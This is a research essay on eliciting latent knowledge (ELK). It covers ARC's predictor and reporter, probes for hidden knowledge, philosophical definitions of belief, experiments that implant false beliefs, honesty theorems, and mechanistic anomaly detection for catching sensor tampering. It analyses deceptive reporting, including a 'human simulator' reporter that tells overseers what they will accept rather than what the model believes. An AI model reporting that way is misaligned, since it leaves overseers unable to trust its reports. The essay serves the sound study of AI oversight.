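### What ARC's reporter reads

In ARC's appendix on generative models, the list of numbers z that the reporter reads comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that describes each example with such a list and then reconstructs the example from it. The network does three things, all with the same weights θ:

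- From the footage so far and the planned actions, it computes how likely each possible z is: p(z | before, action).
- Once it has also seen what the camera showed next, it computes a revised distribution: q(z | before, action, after).
- Given a particular z, it computes how likely each possible continuation of the footage is: p(after | z).

Training adjusts θ to minimise the standard loss for such models:

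loss = KL(q ‖ p) − average of log p(after | z), with z drawn from q

KL measures how far q is from p, and it is zero when they are the same. The loss is therefore low if the later footage rarely forces a big revision and if z contains enough to reconstruct that footage. (ARC's sample code draws z from p instead. This looks like a slip, because training would then only push q to match p, and q would have no reason to take the later footage into account.)

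While the reporter is in training, z comes from q, and a person grades the reporter's answers. For a plan not yet carried out, z has to come from p. Either way, the network computes a new z for every case, while θ stays the same. If z records that the diamond left in a robber's pack, the reporter can include that in its answer. The predictor's general knowledge of robbers, packs and cameras is in θ, which the reporter never receives.

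The reporter needs its own weights to interpret z. For example, it must have learned which coordinates count as "inside the vault". But if someone asks it how thieves loop cameras, it may give an answer it learned from its human graders, and we would learn nothing about θ. A developer could learn about θ indirectly by inventing many cases, changing one action at a time and asking the reporter what happens in each. This reveals general knowledge piecemeal, and only for cases that somebody thinks to try.

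### Giving people the general knowledge

Imitative generalization, one of the strategies that Christiano and colleagues consider, aims at general knowledge directly. It searches for an addition to people's picture of the world, H, that would help them predict the data. Since people can't try out millions of additions, developers train a model to imitate the predictions people would make if they accepted a given H. The search then looks for the H with the highest

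score = log P(H) + sum of log P(outcome | H) over the training cases

where P(H) is how plausible people find H.

Suppose the camera flickers in some of 1,000 clips from the vault, and people can only guess which ones. With logarithms to base 2, guessing scores −1,000. A page explaining that heavy use of one part of the computer's memory corrupts the camera might seem odd to people, so let log P(H) be −50. If the page lets them assign probability 0.9 to the right outcome each time, the clips contribute −152 and the total is −202. A bare list of the 1,000 outcomes would let people predict them perfectly, but if they find every such list equally plausible, log P(H) is −1,000 and the total is the same as for guessing.

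People would then use the winning H to operate the vault and label what happened, and developers would train the reporter on those labels. Christiano and colleagues call the method speculative. Their main objection, which applies even if the search works perfectly, is that the best picture of the world might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. It might also keep the familiar words but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

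They compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. We might recognise ourselves in it within a few years, but they ask how anyone would tell whether a match between the code and everyday objects was correct. This is the original problem again, so having all the general knowledge doesn't guarantee an answer about the case at hand.

We also can't use imitative generalization to learn what a given predictor knows, because it runs a separate search on the same data, using about as much computation as training the predictor. Either the search or the predictor could find things the other missed.

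### Inner models and scratchpads

Activations can contain general knowledge as well as knowledge of the case at hand, as one of ARC's harder examples shows. Suppose the predictor works out which objects are in the vault and then trains a small model to simulate how they will move. The large network computes the small model's weights for this one input, so they are activations of the large network, yet they contain general knowledge about how the objects behave.

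The reporter would have to learn to read a new inner model for every input, which amounts to solving a small ELK problem each time. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to be too slow, since the predictor is already training a model for every input. But they worry that the reporter would train an inner reporter to say what a person would say, making the inner reporter another human simulator.

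In another case, the predictor has an inner model and a scratchpad, which could be pen and paper or a calculating device. To make a good forecast, the inner model may choose to run an algorithm on the scratchpad that builds up knowledge of its own. The inner model might know only that the algorithm forecasts well, while a variable in the algorithm tracks the diamond. A reporter that read only the inner model would then miss the theft.

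Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to contain many such inner models, without clear boundaries. They suggest that people could learn to identify an inner model and apply ELK to it directly, or that the AI could supply evidence that its answer came from a sound method. A good solution to the simple case might also carry over by itself. They had very little idea how hard any of this would be and put the question off until someone solved the simple case. For a definition, it seems best to count knowledge anywhere in the system if the forecast depends on it, because the overseers don't care which component detected the theft.

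Language models that reason in writing already have a kind of scratchpad. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found that written reasoning helps even with simple factual questions that have no steps to work through. It let models give correct answers that they could hardly ever reach without it. But when a model made up facts in its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

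*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that models don't, by default, reason in the way that best retrieves the knowledge stored in their weights, though further training can teach them to. This reasoning needn't be logical or even readable, since it only has to help the model retrieve the fact. So if a model fails to produce a fact, the fact may still be in its weights.

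### Ranking the right answer first

One definition tries to capture such facts by asking whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take every pair of a right and a wrong answer to a question, score both answers with some method, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

Researchers asked a Gemma model which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that is easy to confuse with BMW's B58 engine. They paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones. K is the share of these eight pairs in which the right answer scored higher. When the researchers scored each answer by how likely the model was to write it, K was 3/8. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of saying yes, K was 5/8. A linear probe on the model's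 activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

The first two scores are external because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe's score is internal. The researchers define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it wasn't among them. They trained the probe on other questions, which avoids the main flaw in the *MechELK* definition, that some linear function can pick out almost any answer.

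The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

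Luck could account for some perfect rankings. With one right answer and m wrong ones, a random ranking puts the right one first with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers and about 0.5% for 200. On the spouse questions, Gekhman and colleagues labelled more than 200 different answers per question on average, so luck probably explains little there. It matters more for questions with few candidates, such as the Volvo question, which had only six.

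The wording of the answers is a bigger worry. In the probe's training data, every right answer matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were whatever the model had written. The probe may have learned to give higher scores to answers in the dataset's style, and the right answers that the researchers added always have that style. A good control would add a wrong name from the same dataset and measure how often the probe ranks it first. On the other hand, the right answers in training were also the ones the model was most likely to give. If the probe learned to give likely answers higher scores, that would have lowered the scores of the answers the model never produced.

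K can also be perfect when the model has little confidence in the correct answer. The probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, but K was still perfect because every wrong answer got a lower chance.

### One right answer in fifty

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used a simpler test. They asked a Llama model for the official codes of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the fact as latent if at least one was correct.

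Facts that passed the test were much easier to teach. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 pairs, it learned 98.4% of the latent ones and 69.7% of the others. The latent ones took an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. In another experiment, they trained the model on 400 pairs from a different set of codes and tested it on 379 held-out pairs it had originally got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point, and most of the improvement was among the 40 or so latent facts. These results suggest that the test detects something real about the model.

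Whether one success in 50 means much depends on how many answers are possible. If a model guesses at random among N answers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/N)⁵⁰

| Type of answer | Possible answers | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | over 99.99% |
| Four options | 4 | over 99.99% |
| A capital city | about 200 | 22% |
| A code from the ontology Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used | 18,961 | 0.26% |
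| Any seven-digit number | 10,000,000 | 0.0005% |

The test therefore suits medical codes but is useless for a question like whether the diamond is in the vault. A model that guessed would count as knowing both that the diamond is there and that it is gone. Ranking has a milder version of the same problem. With one right and one wrong answer there is only one pair, so random guessing gets a perfect K half the time.

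Models also guess some codes more often than others. Suppose a model gives the same popular code 10% of the time, whatever the term. In 50 attempts at the term that code belongs to, it has a 99.5% chance of producing the code at least once, and so appearing to know the answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that latent facts were still easier to learn after allowing for how often each code appears in the medical literature. A more direct check would be to count how often the model gives the same code for other terms.

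The number of samples matters too. A model that gives the right code 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of passing with 50 samples and is practically certain to pass with 1,000. *Inside-Out* counts some facts as perfectly known even though the model never produced them in 1,000 attempts, and these facts would almost certainly fail the 50-sample test.

### Whether a stored fact is a known one

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define encoding a fact separately from knowing it. They define both by the model's behaviour, partly because they consider it an open question whether methods that look inside a model can reliably show that it has stored a fact. A model has encoded a fact if it can complete the original Wikipedia passage, or answer a question placed in that passage, more than half the time. It knows the fact only if, without the passage, it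 answers each of four questions, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time.

Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% but couldn't recall 25–33% without written reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Part of this gap may come from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact, but all four to know it. If it had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if recalling a fact were no harder than completing the passage. Tests of the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller. Reversed questions give better evidence that recall is a problem, because models did worse on them when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

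Finding where a model stores a fact therefore doesn't settle whether the model knows it. It settles even less in the vault example, where evidence that θ contains a method for looping cameras doesn't show that the predictor recognised tonight's loop. Facts in the weights can also be about a particular case. When Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to hide its user's gender, fine-tuning put a fact about the present user in the weights.

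ARC's seven signs, L-knowledge, and Halpern and Moses's definition apply to a system in a particular situation, so they at least address ELK's question. K, the 50-sample test, and Calderon and colleagues' two definitions are suited to describing what a model has learned in general, as are measures of how much fine-tuning it takes to bring out an ability.

Experiments can separate the two kinds of knowledge without locating the information first. Developers can test for knowledge of the case by keeping the weights fixed and comparing plans that loop the camera with nearly identical plans that don't. To test for what the model learned in training, they can give the same input to it and to a model that never saw the relevant data, then compare the two models.

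## Knowledge, true belief or degree of confidence

Suppose a thief loops the SmartVault's camera and is about to take the diamond when a noise frightens him away. The predictor doesn't detect the loop, so it concludes from the footage that the diamond is on the pedestal, which is true, but only by luck. Most philosophers would say that the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is. An honest reporter should still answer that it is on the pedestal, because that is what the predictor has concluded. So eliciting latent knowledge may be about eliciting something other than knowledge, such as beliefs or credences (degrees of confidence).

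### Five definitions from philosophy

Researchers often credit a language model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may answer "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another. They adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. In their versions, a model believes a claim if its confidence in that claim is high compared with its confidence in the alternatives.

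| Definition | A model knows a claim if |
|---|---|
| True belief | the claim is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | the claim is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
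| Intellectual virtue | the claim is true, and the model believes it for reasons that aim only at the truth |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably believes the claim and its relevant consequences, and these are true |

When some of the definitions were tried out on a small Llama model, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. These answers contradict each other, so by the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. That seems harsh, since the mistake is in the generalisation about mammals, and plenty of people would make it too. The definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows from a claim, which brings back the problem of logical omniscience. By the predictive definition the model does know that platypuses are mammals, because the generalisation is right most of the time. The model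 also passes the test for justified true belief, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain its answer step by step.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition drew the most agreement, from 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers thought the language models of the time knew anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists.

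This disagreement matters less for ELK than one might expect. Four of the five definitions start with belief and add a further condition, but an honest reporter should report beliefs whether or not they meet that condition. Suppose the predictor has concluded that the diamond is gone because of a coincidence in its training data. Its belief is unjustified and may be false, but a reporter that omitted it would withhold what the overseers had asked for. The fifth definition treats knowledge as basic, and it isn't much help either. If the "knowledge bank" is whatever the model asserts, a model can't hide anything it knows. If it is a separate component, Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found one in an ordinary language model.

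### Tracking the truth

Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to the philosopher Robert Nozick, but the idea is much older, and Nozick's own account was a different one, based on tracking the truth. On his account, Alice knows X if four conditions hold:

1. X is true.
2. Alice believes X.
3. If X were false, Alice wouldn't believe it.
4. If X were true, Alice would believe it.

This gives the expected answer about the frightened thief. If he had taken the diamond, the looped camera would still have shown it and the predictor would still have believed it was there, so the predictor fails the third condition.

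Demski considered using truth-tracking for ELK but wanted to change how we read "if X were false". Suppose the predictor sees somebody push the first domino in a long row and expects the last one to fall. If we imagine the last domino staying up because someone reaches in to hold it, the predictor would still expect it to fall, having seen only the push. On this reading, the third condition implies that the predictor doesn't know what the push will do, which seems wrong. Demski therefore preferred to use conditional probabilities, which measure how often the predictor expects the last domino to fall among the cases where it stays up. In such cases something has usually gone wrong earlier in the row, and the predictor may have seen it and so not expect the last domino to fall.

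He also dropped the first two conditions, because overseers can't check whether X is true and are still trying to find out what the predictor believes. That leaves a correlation between X and the reporter saying X. Demski thought a high correlation was necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter, as long as it held after deployment and not just in training. The caveat matters because a human simulator's answers correlate perfectly with the truth as long as people can't be fooled.

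To describe the ideal answer, Demski imagined an observer whose picture of the world includes the predictor's own computation. Asked about X, the observer gives the probability of X in light of the full record of that computation:

answer = P(X | trace)

If the observer reasons as people do, this means asking people to study the predictor and see what they can work out. Demski called that a bit absurd as a proposal, but thought any solution people could come to trust would have to agree with it.

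This answer can be the opposite of what the predictor believes. Suppose half of all plans lose the diamond, and a flaw makes the predictor conclude that the diamond is safe in 90% of the cases where it is gone and only 10% of the cases where it is safe. An observer who knows these rates and sees the predictor conclude "safe" will assign a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being gone. "Gone" is therefore the more useful answer for anyone guarding the diamond, but a reporter that gave it would be correcting the predictor's belief instead of reporting it.

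### Eliciting beliefs or eliciting truths

Whether that reporter has done its job depends on what we want from ELK. One response to ARC's report, written from a logician's point of view, argues that we should aim to find out what the predictor believes, whether or not it is true. It says philosophers have no rigorous general account of truth that a developer could train towards. A reporter that had to be right about the vault even where the predictor was wrong would also have to do science of its own. Developers would then need a way to check the reporter, and another way to check that method. The response also argues that an AI is trying to do what people want if it does what it thinks they want. To find that out, we need its beliefs, including the false ones, which a reporter that gave the truth instead would not reveal.

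The same response separates three goals of increasing difficulty. The easiest is to get answers that reflect the predictor's beliefs, so far as people have words for them. A harder goal is to get those beliefs in full detail, and the hardest is to also guarantee that they are true. Jade shows why the detail could matter. In 1763, people didn't know that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault holds jadeite, which its owners would care about if they understood the difference, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. If asked whether the jade is still there, a reporter could answer "yes" and be faithful to the predictor's beliefs as far as the question goes. A better reporter would add that its answer leaves out something its listeners have no words for.

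The argument for wanting truth is that the overseers want to keep the diamond. If a thief fools the predictor, an honest report of what the predictor believes won't save the diamond. Demski's interest in truth-tracking came from the same concern, as he cared mainly about whether the information people got out of the model was accurate.

I think belief is the better target for ELK. If the predictor has been fooled, the remedy is better training or better sensors, and neither requires a reporter that knows more than the predictor. If the predictor's beliefs are accurate, reporting them honestly gives the overseers the truth anyway. A reporter that aims for the truth instead of the predictor's beliefs also makes failures harder to diagnose, because a wrong answer could come from the predictor's mistake or from the reporter's attempt to correct it. ARC's success condition fits this choice, since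 it forbids only answers that the model itself "knows" are worse.

### Standards for belief

Aiming at belief helps only if we can tell what a model believes. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. If Alice prefers a bet that pays a dollar when it rains to one that pays a dollar when it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this won't work with language models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if they could. But researchers can read and change a model's activations, which they can't easily do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and set four standards for counting it as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

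**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, though the model may still have false beliefs elsewhere. Philosophers interpreting a speaker of an unknown language similarly assume that she is right about whether it is raining, but leave open whether she is right about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test, and it is true beliefs that would explain why a model does well.

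**Coherence.** If the model is confident that Paris is in France, it should have little confidence that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the model's confidence in it, and degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability. Unlike accuracy, we can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but we can check that the model's confidence in the two possibilities adds up to about 100%.

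**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output, which researchers can test by changing the activations.

The standards work best together. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had looked accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes therefore hadn't found a representation of whether a sentence is true.

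Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to language models using linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results looked best in individual attention heads, the small components that move information from one word to another.

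But a representation of what a person would conclude could meet the first three standards as well as a representation of the truth does. It could even pass the test of use, since training on human ratings rewards models for anticipating what people will think. A model could easily have both representations, and these standards wouldn't tell us which one encodes the model's own view.

### How firmly models hold implanted beliefs

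Experiments that implant false beliefs show how much different signs of belief can disagree. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning on invented documents with editing the weights directly and with asserting the false fact in the prompt. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models would apply a belief in related tasks, they asked them to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in such tasks about as readily as fine-tuned ones, except for the most absurd facts. An ordinary truth probe also tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, for both prompted and fine-tuned models.

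The researchers challenged the models by telling them to answer from first principles and by having another model argue with them over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince the other model. Letting a fine-tuned model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that the prompted models never really believed the facts. That may be right, but firmness is an odd test of whether the predictor believes something. Its belief about tonight's theft is based on tonight's footage, and that belief should change if better evidence arrives. Someone who drops a belief after hearing a good argument may still have held it until then.

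In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to make facts given in a prompt work like facts learned in training. They fine-tuned a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and measured the "belief rate", which is how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from, so its low rate doesn't mean that it rejected the facts.

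Sutradhar and Roger specify that "believes" means "behaves as if it believes". They also used a tool that translates activations from the model's middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but barely appeared in the trained model when the fact was in the tag. Even so, the trained model backed down more easily when challenged than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

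They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever citing the tag in its reasoning or its answer. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that the rate had become less trustworthy because they had trained the model on something very close to the measure. This is a general problem for ELK, since any test of belief that depends on behaviour can become a training target, and a model can learn to pass the test without having the belief.

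### Honesty as the most probable answer

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI has beliefs in a convenient form, so they don't have to find them in a network. They describe the world as a causal model, M*, made up of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and the probabilities that go with the arrows. In their weather example, arrows run from sunshine to the station's measurements. The AI has its own causal model, Mᴬ, which may be wrong. The AI's beliefs are the probabilities Mᴬ gives, conditional on what the AI has observed.

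They can then define two properties of an answer y to a question about a variable Y:

- The answer is truthful if Y really does equal y.
- The answer is honest if no other value of Y is more probable according to Mᴬ, given what the AI has observed.

An AI with a bad model of the world can therefore be honest but wrong, like the referee who mistakenly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. This definition is one of the few precise enough to complete ARC's success condition. The direct translator passes and the human simulator fails whenever a plan fools people but not the predictor.

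Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI's observations are enough to settle the answer and the AI is capable enough. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, an AI that keeps making nearly optimal decisions however its environment changes must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. If the observations settle the answer, M* gives the true value a probability of 1. As the AI gets more capable, Mᴬ gets closer to M*, so Mᴬ must eventually give the true value a probability above one half. The true value is then the most probable one, so the honest answer is also the true answer.

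The condition about observations is very demanding. Friedl and colleagues first require only that the AI be in a position to guess correctly, but they show that, under their definition, this is the same as being in a position to be certain. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time therefore don't meet the condition. If the footage and the planned actions leave even a small real chance of theft, the theorem doesn't apply.

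### Why rewarding good answers may not be enough

Suppose developers train the AI by rewarding answers that match an evaluator's best guess. Mistakes in the training labels then favour the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the AI can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every fully capable AI trained this way is dishonest.

The main theorem covers the more hopeful case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one elsewhere. The proof compares an AI that aims to give the answer most likely to be true with one that aims to give the answer the evaluator will accept. Both behave perfectly in training, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between AIs with equal training performance may produce either one.

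*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. Its theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest AI, but it doesn't show that dishonest ones are likely. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have biases, for example towards some kinds of simple solution, and if developers knew that theirs favoured honest AIs, the theorem wouldn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a method that inspects activations to choose between honest and dishonest AIs. The theorem is best seen as a precise version of ARC's original worry about the two reporters, and it doesn't rule out the same kinds of solution.

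Friedl and colleagues also make two assumptions that limit the definition of honesty itself. The AI's causal model must have the same variables as the real one, and people's questions must refer to those variables without ambiguity. If the predictor tracks only physical fields, Mᴬ has no variable for the diamond, and an honest answer about it is undefined. They acknowledge this and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

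They also assume that every AI makes optimal use of its causal model, which is logical omniscience again, in terms of probability. Suppose the predictor has registered that the guard's keycard opened the vault and that the guard went to hospital, but has never connected the two. Its causal model makes an intruder very probable, so under this definition it believes there is an intruder, and a reporter that says there isn't one is lying. It would be fairer to say that the predictor overlooked something.

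### Best guesses and credences

The most probable answer can still be more likely to be false than true. Suppose the predictor's credences are 0.4 that the diamond is on the pedestal, 0.35 that it is in a robber's pack and 0.25 that it is already out of the country. An honest reporter asked where the diamond is has to say "on the pedestal", although the predictor's credence in that answer is below 0.5.

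If someone instead asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the honest answer is "no", because the predictor has credence 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 that it is somewhere else. So the reporter can honestly say either that the diamond is on the pedestal or that it isn't, depending on how people divide up the possibilities. An overseer who heard only that it is on the pedestal would probably approve the plan.

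Friedl and colleagues recognise that a listener might want a different kind of answer. The listener might ask whether the AI actually believes any value, and a reporter in this case could say that it doesn't. Or the listener might want the credences themselves. They chose the best guess because it is conceptually simpler and because language models usually state facts in ordinary sentences. The credences are more useful for a safety decision. A best guess of "on the pedestal" could come with a credence of 0.4 or 0.999, and overseers might reasonably want to reject every plan with more than a 1% chance of theft.

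Some evidence suggests that language models have credences to report. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which off-the-shelf models read sequences of symbols produced by 40 artificial processes. Each process moves at random between hidden states, and the symbols give only partial clues to the current state. At every point in a sequence, one can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. Linear probes trained on a fifth of the positions in a sequence recovered these probabilities from the activations at the remaining positions better than the controls did. The probes were trained to predict the correct probabilities, so the result is less informative about models whose credences are wrong.

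A proper scoring rule is a way of rewarding forecasts so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual credences. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the Brier score. If someone reports a credence of x in a claim, we pay them

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false

Suppose we reward the reporter this way for each of the three places the diamond could be. The table gives its average total reward for three possible reports, if the predictor's credences are right.

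| Report | Pedestal | Robber's pack | Abroad | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's credences | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | $2.345 |
| All three equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | $2.333 |
| Certainly on the pedestal | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1.800 |

The predictor's own credences earn the most. If we instead pay a dollar for a correct single answer, "on the pedestal" earns 40 cents on average and the other two earn 35 and 25 cents, so the reporter does best by giving its best guess and has no reason to reveal how unsure it is. (Friedl and colleagues cite a proof that no scoring rule can elicit a forecaster's single most probable value. That proof is about quantities that vary continuously, and with a short list of options the simple reward works.)

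Herrmann and Levinstein's objection that models can't receive money matters less during training, where the score can serve as the reward. Language models learn to predict text under a proper scoring rule, and a predictor could learn to forecast footage in the same way, because its forecasts can later be checked against the actual footage. But someone has to decide what happened to the diamond before a prediction about it can be scored.

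Asking for credences doesn't help if the plan has fooled the evaluator who judges whether the diamond is there. Suppose the predictor is 95% sure that the diamond is gone and 90% sure that the evaluator will decide it is there. Under a Brier score, computed here as one minus the squared error, reporting a credence of 0.05 that the diamond is there scores about 0.19 on average, while reporting 0.9 scores 0.91. The scoring rule therefore elicits the predictor's credence about what the evaluator will say.

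## Knowledge defined by explaining the model's predictions

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to an approach that doesn't start by training a reporter. Christiano described this joint work with his colleague Mark Xu in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He had previously looked for the part of the predictor that stores "the diamond is safe". Now he asked why the predictor so often forecasts footage in which the diamond looks safe, and whether the usual explanation covers the plan under consideration. If that explanation doesn't cover the plan, the predictor has forecast safe-looking footage for some other reason, such as tampering.

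Christiano wanted a mechanistic explanation of the predictor's forecasts, based on its weights and the kinds of input it receives. He thinks this should be possible because the weights determine the forecasts by themselves once training has fixed them. Training explains why the predictor forecasts steady pictures of a diamond, since it made the predictor match reality and real diamonds tend to stay where they are, but a mechanistic explanation would show how the weights produce those forecasts. One predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. Another might simulate light bouncing off atoms and arrive at a steady picture through a long physics calculation.

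### Three sensors and one diamond

Suppose three sensors watch the pedestal, and each shows "safe" exactly when the diamond is there, which is half the time. If the sensors were independent, all three would show "safe" with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Instead, the probability is 0.5, because the same diamond affects all of them. A predictor trained on their readings will reproduce the 0.5, so something in its computation must account for the extra 0.375. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu gave a two-sensor version, in which the joint probability is 50% instead of the 25% expected from independent sensors. He proposed identifying the diamond as whatever normally explains the difference, so developers don't need to find a variable labelled "diamond".

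Now suppose that when the diamond is gone, each sensor still shows "safe" 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the diamond is gone and all three sensors are wrong is 0.5 × 0.01³ = 0.0000005, or about one in a million of the cases where they all show "safe". An explanation can leave out this coincidence and still account for more than 99.999% of those cases.

Suppose a thief then takes the diamond and tampers with each sensor separately. The predictor correctly forecasts three "safe" readings, but the diamond's presence doesn't explain them, and the developers' explanation of the training data doesn't cover three faults at once. The developers should therefore reject the plan, even if they don't know how the tampering works.

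Xu acknowledged that this is odd, because the explanation still allows each sensor to go wrong, and if each of the three shows "safe", then obviously all three do. The method works only if an explanation can include the separate faults without including this obvious conclusion. Assuming logical omniscience would therefore make the method useless, whereas in the earlier definitions the assumption was only unrealistic.

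The method handles a perfect fake better than ARC's earlier signs of knowledge did. In Christiano's example, the image is normally stable because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica doesn't fit the usual explanation. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. The method compares how the predictor reached its forecasts, so we don't have to choose a counterfactual in which the diamond stayed.

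If the predictor also fails to detect the swap, it will predict the footage in the usual way and the method will not flag anything. That is the right result for ELK, because the predictor has no knowledge of the swap to elicit.

### Which explanations count

A real predictor may have thousands of separate reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and nobody will have labelled the bad ones. ARC therefore proposes a cautious test. Suppose the reasons don't overlap and account for the safe-looking forecasts with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Developers prepare the training data carefully enough to be confident that tampering and other bad reasons make up less than a small share ε of the total. They call a set of reasons S plausibly good if

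sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

For a new plan, they look for the plausibly good set that explains the forecast worst. If that set fails to explain it, they treat the plan as suspect.

This can raise false alarms. If there are 1,000 equally common good reasons and ε is 0.001, we can leave out any one of them and still have a plausibly good set. Every safe-looking forecast then becomes suspicious, because we can leave out whichever reason produced it. A smaller ε fixes this but requires cleaner training data.

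We also have to restrict how people may divide up an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this in Conway's Game of Life, where a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on only 0.0001% of steps, but it does so 100 times as often. The explanation is that a glider sometimes appears at the start and meets nothing on its way from A to B. To find out whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals, we check both that a glider appeared and that it met nothing on the way.

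But someone could pick a rare feature of the new case, such as one distant cell being alive, and split the explanation into "a glider travels and the cell is alive" and "a glider travels and the cell is dead". Dropping the first part barely affects how well the explanation fits the training data, but the explanation no longer covers the new case. Every input has a rare feature, so this trick would make every input count as an anomaly. ARC hopes to prevent it by starting from a single explanation and only allowing people to delete parts of it, because an explanation that includes nothing about the distant cell has no such parts to delete.

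### Heuristic arguments

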